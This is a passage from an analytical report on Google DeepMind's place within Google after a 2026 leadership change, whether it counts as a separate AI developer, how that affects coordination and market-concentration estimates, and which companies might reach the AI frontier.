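After the merger, Google Research still built some models. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving all model building into Google DeepMind, so that the most compute-intensive work would happen in one place and product teams would know where to go for models. Google Research kept computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science.

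The Responsible AI teams, which had stayed in Google Research in 2023, also moved to Google DeepMind. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to a central Trust and Safety group, and Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features. So the lab gained control over how Google builds models, but the parent company kept a say in when they are ready for release.

The Gemini app moved into Google DeepMind in October 2024. Until then, Google DeepMind had built the models while a different division ran the chatbot most people used to try them. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected the move to get new models into the app sooner and make post-training more efficient, because the app's developers could pass on what they learned from users. The teams working on Google's voice assistant for phones and homes went to the devices division instead.

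When the lab took over the app, it became responsible for a mass-market product, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. Hassabis, who had asked for a separate legal structure five years earlier, now called Google DeepMind the "AI engine room of Google".

In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional title of chief AI architect and the job of getting AI into Google's products faster. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), he was to move from London to California. He reported to Pichai in the new role and continued to report to Hassabis as chief technology officer.

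### Delays and departures in 2026

Google began 2026 as one of the leaders. Gemini 3 had done so well in late 2025 that OpenAI declared a code red of its own. At its developer conference in May, Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and that the model was still unreleased in August.

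Google told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing. The company acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and agentic tasks, and said its teams were focused on both.

Three engineers at the lab blamed the delay on a failure to make coding a priority. One of them traced the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. An employee who had worked on training models gave Axios a similar account (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*). If they are right, being part of Google contributed to the delay, since a lab without a search business to defend could have put more effort into coding, as Anthropic did. Albergotti (2026) estimated in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that Google's models were about six months behind the frontier on coding by early August.

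Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that low morale was also contributing to the delays. Some blamed exhaustion from always being behind, and one engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Others were angry about an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that over 580 people at Google, including senior researchers at the lab, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the deal in June.

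The Pentagon dispute also shows that Google was making the decisions. DeepMind's founders had once sought a structure that would keep powerful AI out of a single company's control, but in 2026 the lab's researchers had to petition Google's chief executive about how the company used their models. Some London staff started a union drive in May to regain some leverage. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

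Several well-known researchers left. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. Employees mentioned aggressive recruiting by rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in a lab before it went public.

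Google denied that morale was holding back its models or that the Pentagon deal was causing many people to leave. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted. Google could still have suffered serious losses, because Shazeer is only one person among thousands in an attrition rate. The employees' accounts are also limited, since they come from at most about ten people, who spoke to reporters at Google's lowest point of the year.

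### The change of 5 August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff about the new arrangement on 5 August.

- Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He still runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, and advises the lab on models and research.
- Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools.
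- Dean left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company for automating research, with the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat. Google is an investor and its cloud supplier.

Hassabis said his reason was that AGI was near, and that he wanted time for "the big picture". Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Kavukcuoglu said in his own memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), that his main concern was delivering the planned Gemini models. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports.

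Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking gave Albergotti another explanation. They said that the handover had been at least a year in the making, that nobody had forced him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Kavukcuoglu had started reporting to Pichai 14 months earlier, which supports their account. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that senior leaders in Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu, who had worked with them more closely than Hassabis had, and expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented.

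Engineers at the lab told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They also thought the lab would lose some independence without its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

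The change probably did make it easier for Google to direct the lab, although the engineers' fears look exaggerated on paper. Pichai already ran the parent company before August and could overrule Hassabis, and Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind in its early years and started its deep-learning team. But overruling a founder with a Nobel Prize is awkward, especially if he might resign in protest. A senior vice president whom Pichai has just appointed has much less protection of that kind.

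Losing technical leaders was at least as serious as the change of titles. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president at the lab, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, left with Dean for Discovery Loop, and Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, who had led Gemini together, all left within about two months.

### Gemini 4

Google recovered faster than the August reports had suggested. It released Gemini 4 Argon eight weeks after the reorganisation, before Gemini 3.5 Pro had appeared, and Carbon and Neon followed by mid-November. Carbon's second place among coding agents suggests Google had largely fixed the weakness its engineers had complained about.

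Little of the credit belongs to the reorganisation, because Google said in the summer that it was already training Gemini 4, and Hassabis praised the model's progress in the memo that announced his new role. It is also unclear from the dates whether he or Kavukcuoglu deserves more credit, since Albergotti's sources say Kavukcuoglu had been taking over the running of Gemini for at least a year. The three departed leads may also have contributed to the new models before they left. The first generation of Gemini that the lab plans and trains without them will be a better test of the new arrangement.

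## Whether to count Google and Google DeepMind as one developer

Google and Google DeepMind are one developer and should appear on a list once. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, chose the lab's current head and oversees how its chips are divided among projects, and no other team at Google trains frontier models. Naming the lab separately is still useful in some comparisons, because it runs its own research and publishes its own safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic are different because the much larger companies they depend on for money and chips can't tell them what to train.

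### Five questions about control

Two organisations count as separate actors if they could make different decisions about the same model, or about the same agreement with a competitor. Ownership alone doesn't settle this. DeepMind had the same owner in 2022 as it has now, yet it and Google Brain were training rival language models. Five questions help to establish whether two organisations could decide differently.

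1. Who can replace the lab's head?
2. Who decides what the lab trains and releases?
3. Who allocates its compute?
4. Could another team in the same company train a frontier model on its own?
5. Whom do the lab's safety commitments bind?

The first three questions matter most, because a company that picks the lab's head, controls its releases and allocates its chips will win any dispute with it. The answer to the fourth shows whether the company contains more than one lab, and the answer to the fifth shows who is accountable for a broken promise.

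| Question | Google in 2022 | Google in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the head? | Alphabet, as the owner of DeepMind | Pichai, who appointed the current head in August |
| Who decides on models? | DeepMind and Google Brain each planned their own | The lab's head, who reports to Pichai; Google sets launch requirements |
| Who allocates compute? | Google paid for both labs, which used it on separate plans | Pichai, who reviews it by project and team |
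| Could another team train a frontier model? | Yes: Brain trained PaLM while DeepMind trained Chinchilla | No, unless Pichai reverses his 2024 decision |
| Whom do safety commitments bind? | Google, through its AI principles | Google, though the lab writes the framework |

In 2022, Alphabet could have replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind, but it let two teams build competing models with its money. A list of labs was therefore right to give Google two entries then, while a list of possible parties to an agreement needed only one. Today Google should have one entry on both kinds of list.

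### The case for one actor

The change of leadership in August 2026 answers the first question. Hassabis may have left the job entirely by choice, but Pichai decided where Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, would report and did not give him the title of chief executive. Neither Pichai's memo to staff nor Hassabis's mentions approval by a board of the lab's own.

Cai reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that a Google spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind. This makes the lab look more independent, but Pichai gave him that authority and can take it back.

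Kavukcuoglu also has to deal with Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who no longer holds an executive title. One of Cai's sources said Brin told hundreds of employees in April that the lab should move faster. Another said Brin was using his implicit power as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. Founders can interfere in independent companies too, but Brin's power comes from Google, not DeepMind.

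The evidence on compute is more direct because Pichai has described the process himself. He told Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, that he sets aside an hour each week to work on how Google's AI chips are allocated. He can see how much compute each project and team is using. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, also competes with the lab and the cloud business for chips.

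Google DeepMind benefits from this process. In July, Pichai told investors that Google's first priority in allocating its TPUs was what it needed to compete at the frontier (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). In October, he said that giving the lab first claim on compute meant "forgoing short-term revenues" in the cloud business (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*).

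That priority is weak evidence of the lab's power, because it is Pichai's policy and the lab has no known contract that would stop him from changing it. Cloud customers do have contracts, and Pichai told Cheeky Pint that anything Google commits to a customer is "sacrosanct". An outside customer, including a rival such as Anthropic, therefore has a firmer claim to the chips it has reserved than Google's own lab has to the chips it uses. Epoch AI's estimate that the lab used 46% of Google's running compute reflects Google's choices in 2025, and Pichai could choose differently next year.

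The lab and the cloud business have argued over chips. Cai reports that senior people in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease those tensions. Departments of one company often want different things, but they still count as one actor as long as somebody above them can settle the argument, as Pichai can here. He also decides how the company's money is divided more broadly. In a keynote described in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, he said half of Google's capital spending was going to the cloud business.

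The fourth question has had a clear answer since April 2024, when Pichai moved all model building into Google DeepMind. He had also been unifying Google's machine-learning infrastructure teams, partly for "smarter compute allocation". Google Research probably still has enough good engineers to train a language model, but it couldn't get the chips for a frontier model without Pichai's approval. A second lab could therefore appear inside Google only if he wanted it.

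More of the lab's staff now report to the parent company as well. At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move from the lab into corporate Google, two people told Cai. They also said day-to-day work at the lab would stay the same. Even so, losing those teams would make it harder for the lab to leave Google.

### What still sets the lab apart

Google says the lab keeps its research autonomy, and there is some evidence for this. Google DeepMind does research that no product team asked for, and it has safety researchers, a published framework, a British legal entity and employees who openly oppose some of Google's contracts. In counting developers, each of these matters only to the extent that it could change a decision about a model.

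The research agenda has the longest history. Cai reports that under Hassabis the lab pursued a wider range of projects than its rivals did. Staff under some of the most senior leaders, including Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Both men left in August, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. Such research can affect what Google can build several years from now, but it gives the researchers no say over whether Google releases the next Gemini.

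Tests under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, could delay a model that Google's product teams want to ship. The framework describes levels of dangerous capability, for example in helping with cyberattacks, and the lab tests its models for signs that they are approaching one. If a model reaches a level, the framework calls for protections against misuse or theft.

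But the framework doesn't make the lab independent of Google, because Google can revise it and sells the models it covers. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, including Google, to follow the frameworks they publish. If the lab's tests stopped a release, the legal duty to comply would fall on the developer as a whole.

Safety staff can't make management act on their warnings. Nolan reports that Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned over the Pentagon deal, said months of internal advocacy had achieved nothing and that he had even tried to enlist Dean. The dispute shows that senior researchers at the lab could oppose an important decision about Gemini without being able to stop it. It doesn't show what would happen if the safety team objected to the release of a dangerous model, because it was about how a customer could use Gemini.

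The British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, matters least. Under UK law, shareholders can remove a company's directors by a simple majority vote, so a sole owner can replace the whole board. The company does affect which employment law covers the London staff and their union drive. If British authorities require an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Staff would need a voluntary agreement to bargain over anything else, such as a say in military contracts.

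Employees have changed Google's decisions before. In 2018, after an employee backlash against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nolan traces the union drive to February 2025, when Google removed the pledge from its AI principles after almost seven years. Google signed the classified Gemini deal 14 months later.

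People from across Google signed the open letter against the Pentagon deal, so it is also hard to attribute this pressure to Google DeepMind as a separate body.

Jeff Dean's departure is a further reason to doubt that the lab has much autonomy. His new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose besides profit. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for choices that aren't purely in a company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). This is modest evidence, because founders usually praise the freedom of a new company, but Dean knew the lab from inside and evidently thought he would have more freedom elsewhere.

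Google DeepMind would merit its own entry only if Google gave it a board that Pichai could not replace, a guaranteed supply of chips and the right to refuse a release. DeepMind's founders sought something like such a board before 2021, but Google turned them down.

### How published lists name Google

Published lists differ mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI names "Google DeepMind" in its data on who uses AI chips, where it tries to exclude work such as choosing advertisements. It names "Google" in its data on who owns the chips. Each name is correct for what the data measures.

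Artificial Analysis compares models that customers can use, and its list of model makers includes "Google" alongside Meta and SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind trains Google's models, but customers buy them from Google, so a reader would find the same score under either name.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index lists "Google DeepMind" on its scorecard but uses "Meta" for a company whose lab also has its own name. It lists a third company under the name of a business unit, "Alibaba Cloud". This inconsistency makes the index a poor guide to which organisations are separate actors, though its purpose is to grade safety practices. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists the six areas covered in the previous edition: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

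The name "Google DeepMind" can mislead readers about governance, since the people with power over the lab work for Google and Alphabet. Readers should take a governance grade beside that name as a grade for the parent company too. The name does suit the grades for safety frameworks and risk assessment, because the lab writes its own framework and does much of the assessment.

The US government's testing agreements also name Google DeepMind. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) to test models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). These followed August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With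 Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. MeriTalk's headline shortens the lab's name to "Google".

A testing agency has good reason to name the lab, because the lab has the unreleased models and the engineers who can explain them. But the name in an announcement doesn't show which legal entity is bound, or who at Google can decide how to respond to a bad result.

| List | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
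| Epoch AI, chip users | Google DeepMind | Compute for the lab's research and for running its models |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Google | All the AI chips that Alphabet owns |
| Artificial Analysis | Google | Capability of the models |
| Future of Life Institute | Google DeepMind | Safety practices |
| CAISI agreements | Google DeepMind | Testing before release, and research |
| Frontier Model Forum | Google | Membership of an industry body |
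| EU code of practice | Google | Signature of a voluntary code |

Each of these lists gives Google a single entry, but someone who combines them, for instance by matching names automatically, could count Google twice. Adding Google DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e to Google's 4.98 million would also inflate the total, because it counts the lab's chips twice.

The simplest solution is to list the developer as "Google (Google DeepMind)" and add a column for the parent company. Sentences about contracts, chips and legal duties should name Google, and those about research and safety tests should name the lab.

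### Meta and SpaceX

The five questions give the same result for Meta's and SpaceX's labs as for Google's, but the answers for OpenAI and Anthropic are different.

| Question | Meta Superintelligence Labs | SpaceXAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the head? | Meta | SpaceX | OpenAI's board | Anthropic's board |
| Who decides on models? | Meta | SpaceX | OpenAI | Anthropic |
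| Who allocates compute? | Meta | SpaceX | OpenAI, within its cloud contracts | Anthropic, within its cloud contracts |
| Could another team train a frontier model? | Not without Meta's chips | Not without SpaceX's chips | Microsoft has a lab of its own | Google and Amazon have labs of their own |
| Whom do safety commitments bind? | Meta | SpaceXAI, often under its old name | OpenAI | Anthropic |

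Meta Superintelligence Labs has had less of a separate identity than DeepMind. Epoch AI identifies Meta AI and FAIR as its earlier names, and all three belonged to Meta from the start. Zuckerberg decides how much it can spend.

The fourth question is hardest to decide for Meta. Its advertising and social media businesses train large recommendation models, some on thousands of chips. Like language models, these are transformers, and the staff who build them have relevant skills. But they aren't building general-purpose models, and they would need Zuckerberg's support to start.

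Elon Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI before the purchase that created SpaceXAI, so the sale changed who owned the lab more than who ran it. SpaceX now decides whether to use the chips in its Colossus data centres to train Grok or rent them to Google and Anthropic. The lab and its parent belong in one entry. Older documents, including the European code of practice and the CAISI agreement, still use the name xAI, so someone compiling a list could count the lab twice.

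### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. That share has probably changed since, because OpenAI has kept raising money. Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board, and it gave up its non-voting observer position in July 2024. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors.

Microsoft had too little formal control over OpenAI to stop its board from dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. The board told Microsoft, by far the biggest investor, only just before the public announcement. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept, which helped to bring Altman back within five days. By the first of the five questions, OpenAI was a separate actor, though it had to take Microsoft's wishes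 seriously.

Microsoft also has less power over OpenAI's compute than when it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft lost the right to be offered new contracts first, though OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, so no single supplier could shut it down.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI may not control. Epoch AI points out that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research.

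Microsoft trains models in its own lab and has its own agreement with CAISI, so it should be listed separately from OpenAI. Of the two, only OpenAI is at the frontier on current evidence.

### Anthropic, Google and Amazon

Google's relationship with Anthropic is harder to classify than Microsoft's with OpenAI, because Google has its own frontier lab, which competes with the company it funds. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, a board seat or a board observer, according to court documents that became public in March 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, also without a board seat. Anthropic has raised far more money since, so both stakes may have changed. Anthropic's board answers to shareholders and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of the directors.

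Google earns money from its shares in Anthropic, from renting chips to Anthropic, and from a cut of Claude sales through Google Cloud. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of the gross margin on sales made through them. Gross margin is the revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, mostly compute.

Suppose a company spends $100 on Claude through Google Cloud, and the gross margin is 60%. About $40 pays Google for computing, Google takes another $30 as its cut, and Anthropic keeps $30. Google receives about $70, though some of that covers the cost of running the chips. It would receive the full $100 if the customer chose Gemini, so it would still rather sell Gemini, but it loses much less to Anthropic than it would to a rival in which it had no financial stake.

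These shared sales were still small in 2025. Anthropic paid all its cloud partners, including Google, a total of $360 million in revenue shares that year, or 8% of its revenue.

Google probably has more influence over Anthropic through the supply of chips than through its shares. Google can't take back chips that Anthropic has already reserved without breaking a contract, but it can decide how many more to offer, and Pichai has said that the needs of Google's own lab come first. In October he said a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027, EconoTimes reports. When chips are scarce, Google could slow a competitor's growth just by putting its own lab first.

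Anthropic has some protection against this. Amazon supplied more of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 than Google did. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, roughly half of its total. Anthropic added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers in 2026.

Google would also hurt itself by treating Anthropic badly. Anthropic's commitment of about $121 billion equals nearly a quarter of the $514 billion in business that Google Cloud had signed but not yet delivered as of July, according to Haranas.

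The Pentagon contracts are the best test of whether all this amounts to control. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals for classified use of AI in 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products, as Nolan recounts. Anthropic rejected terms that its two big investors, Google and Amazon, had accepted. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected to the same kind of deal, for some of the same reasons, but Google provided Gemini to the Pentagon anyway.

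That contrast is why Anthropic has its own entry and Google DeepMind doesn't. Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, which gives the two companies some shared interests but doesn't let Google decide what Anthropic does with Claude.

The Pentagon dispute is limited evidence because it didn't threaten Google's business. Google might use what influence it has if Anthropic did something that would badly damage Google, and no public case has tested that yet.

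### What the count changes

Counting errors matter most in analyses of coordination. If developers wanted to agree to a sacrifice, such as a pause in training, each would have to believe that the others would comply. A group of n developers has n(n−1)/2 pairs. Counting five developers instead of four raises the number of pairs from 6 to 10, because the fifth has to build trust with each of the other four.

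The five US developers whose compute Epoch AI estimates form 10 pairs. Listing DeepMind separately from Google makes six names and 15 pairs. One of the extra pairs is Google and DeepMind, which don't need an agreement with each other because Pichai can give orders to both. The other four duplicate existing pairs, since a promise from Google to Anthropic, for example, also binds DeepMind.

The error also makes an agreement look less likely to hold. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. The chance that all n do so is then 0.9^n.

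| How the list treats Google | Developers | Pairs | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic as one bloc | 4 | 6 | 66% |
| Google once, Anthropic separately | 5 | 10 | 59% |
| Google and DeepMind as two, Anthropic separately | 6 | 15 | 53% |

The 90% figure is only an example, and real developers don't decide independently, since each is more likely to comply if the others do. Counting pairs can also exaggerate the difficulty. If all the developers let one trusted inspector check them, five developers need five relationships with the inspector instead of ten with each other. Listing DeepMind separately from Google would still add one unnecessary inspection, but the error would be smaller than when counting pairs.

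Counting DeepMind separately from Google is a proportionally larger mistake on a short list. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the three developers at the frontier at the end of 2026, judging by their public models. They form three pairs, and counting DeepMind as a fourth developer doubles that to six.

Counting Google twice in an analysis of competition makes the field look less concentrated than it is. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the competitors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal competitors score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same score.

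Compute can stand in for market share here. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had 28% of the five labs' combined compute, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta Superintelligence Labs 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration comes to about 2,215, equivalent to 4.5 equal competitors. Splitting Google's share evenly between Google and Google DeepMind lowers the index to about 1,883, equivalent to 5.3 equal competitors, which overstates the number by about 0.8.

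Leaving out Google's stake in Anthropic creates the opposite error. A merger of the two would raise the index by twice the product of their shares, or about 1,000 points. For a passive stake, economists use a smaller adjustment, the size of the stake multiplied by both shares. Google's 14% stake would add 0.14 × 25.8 × 19.4, or 70 points, which is 7% of the effect of a merger. Treating Google and Anthropic as one company would therefore distort the index much more than ignoring the stake.

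The adjustment covers only the shares and leaves out the chip contracts, which connect more of these companies. Among the ten pairs of developers, at least four have a significant tie:

- Google holds shares in Anthropic and rents chips to it.
- Google holds shares in SpaceX, which Pichai mentioned to Cheeky Pint, and rents chips from it.
- Meta agreed in 2025 to buy $10 billion of cloud computing from Google over six years, according to Epoch AI.
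- Anthropic rents most of its SpaceX capacity at Colossus 1, which SpaceX built for Grok.

Google is in three of the four, and OpenAI is in none. OpenAI's main suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, are outside the group.

These ties could make coordination easier or harder. Google loses less when Anthropic does well, so it has a weaker reason to race against Anthropic than against OpenAI. A supplier also knows roughly how many chips its customer has, which could help verify a limit on training. But SpaceX and Google earn rent when their rivals train more, so both would lose income from a pause. OpenAI might also doubt that Google would report a violation by a company it owns shares in.

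A list can record all of this without changing the count. Each developer gets one entry, with one column for the company that controls it and another for investors and suppliers that compete with it. For Anthropic, the first column is empty and the second contains Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

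## Which US and European companies could reach the frontier

Meta and SpaceXAI are the companies most likely to join Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the frontier. Both probably came within three months of the best model during 2026, and both have the chips to try again. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could afford a frontier lab but have less reason to build one. Mistral and the new American start-ups have good researchers but far too little compute, unless someone much richer backs them. Whether any of these companies catches up depends as much on how fast the leaders improve as on its own work, and AI is probably speeding up the leaders' research.

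### What entry takes

A developer needs chips, electricity, data, experienced researchers, and enough money to pay for them for several years. The money can come from revenue, as it increasingly does at Anthropic, or from an owner who tolerates losses, as at Meta.

Data seems to be the smallest obstacle. In early 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked Anthropic first of five US labs for its models and last for its data, in *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*. Experienced researchers are harder to do without. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who says labs must run experiments to get the algorithm right before they commit to a large training run. People who have done this at a leading lab know which experiments to skip.

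The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Those estimates cover energy and a share of the price of the hardware. A company that rents its chips also pays the cloud provider's margin, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for that case:

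cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, but training achieves only a share of that speed, called utilisation. At 25% utilisation, a run of this size would take about 560 million H100-hours and cost $1.1 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, which puts the cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion.

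Research costs several times as much as the final training run. Final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, compared with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. At those shares, a company whose final run costs $1.1 billion would spend $5–12 billion on R&D compute in total.

A competitive fleet costs even more. One gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 servers provides about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, while a separate Epoch AI estimate is $44 billion. Epoch AI calculates that owning and running the data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the servers last only three years. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would cost each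 company $43–51 billion a year at $8.5 billion per gigawatt.

Data centres also take time to build, even for companies with enough money. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A company that starts building in January 2027 will have its chips running in early 2029, so anyone who wants to compete sooner has to rent capacity from a company that already has a data centre.

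### How to judge a candidate

Three comparisons give a rough forecast for any company.

1. Measure its gap in months just after a major release, when the figure is fairest to it.
2. Compare that with the gap after its previous major releases.
3. Compare the growth of its compute with that of the leaders. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

A company that doubles its compute every year is therefore falling further behind. Even a company that increases its compute budget fivefold a year would need four and a half years to catch up with OpenAI, if it started with a tenth of OpenAI's budget and OpenAI's grew threefold a year.

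Capability can be projected in the same way. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a company whose best model is 12 months behind trails by 14 points. If the company improves by 21 points a year, it gains 7 points a year on the leaders and needs a year and a half to cut the gap to 3.5 points, which would put it three months behind.

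The result depends heavily on the assumption that the leaders keep to their old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study in 2026 of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs.

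The table applies those multiples to the leaders from today and leaves the candidate at 21 points a year.

| Leaders' pace | Points a year | Time until the candidate is within three months | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 14 | 1.5 years | none, the candidate is ahead |
| 1.1 times | 15.4 | 1.8 years | none, the candidate is ahead |
| 1.4 times | 19.6 | 6.5 years | 6 months |
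| 2 times | 28 | never | 15 months |
| 2.9 times | 40.6 | never | 22 months |

Between April and November 2026, the record rose at about 25 points a year, 1.8 times the older rate. That pace may not continue beyond those seven months, but the bottom half of the table is closer to it than the top half.

AI can speed up the candidate too, since anyone can buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. If both paces doubled, to 28 points a year for the leaders and 42 for the candidate, the candidate would gain the 14 points it needs to reach the leaders' current level in four months. After half a year, it would be within three months of them. So automated research helps the leaders stay ahead only if they get more out of it than their pursuers do. They probably get somewhat more, because they can use their newest models before selling them, and OpenAI's internal models appear to be about one release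 ahead of its products.

### What past cases show

Real companies don't move along straight lines. They fall behind for months and then recover most of the distance with one release.

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. In the spring of 2025 the company was still nearly a year behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, but Grok 4 brought it within about a month that July. xAI relied heavily on chips, starting with a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it built in 2024. But Transformer points out that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model at the time. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements other labs had made, which would explain why so much compute let xAI catch up with them but not pass them.

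Meta was about five months behind the frontier in July 2024. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, and it released no strong successor over the following months, so the gap had grown to more than 19 months by February 2026. Meta cut the gap to about two months in April 2026 with Muse Spark. It had plenty of chips throughout, so a shortage of compute can't explain why it fell behind. The recovery came about ten months after Zuckerberg set up a new lab, and the changes before it were mostly in staff and management.

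Google's public models slid to seventh place in the summer of 2026, but Google was already training Gemini 4. The same slide would have been a much worse sign for a company with no known successor in training.

The companies that made these three recoveries all had very rich owners, and the recoveries are famous partly because they worked. Inflection AI, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and had thousands of Nvidia's best chips on order. Within a year Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of the staff. Mistral, unlike xAI, has fallen further behind the frontier, from under five months in July 2024 to almost 18 months in February 2026.

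### What forecasters expected

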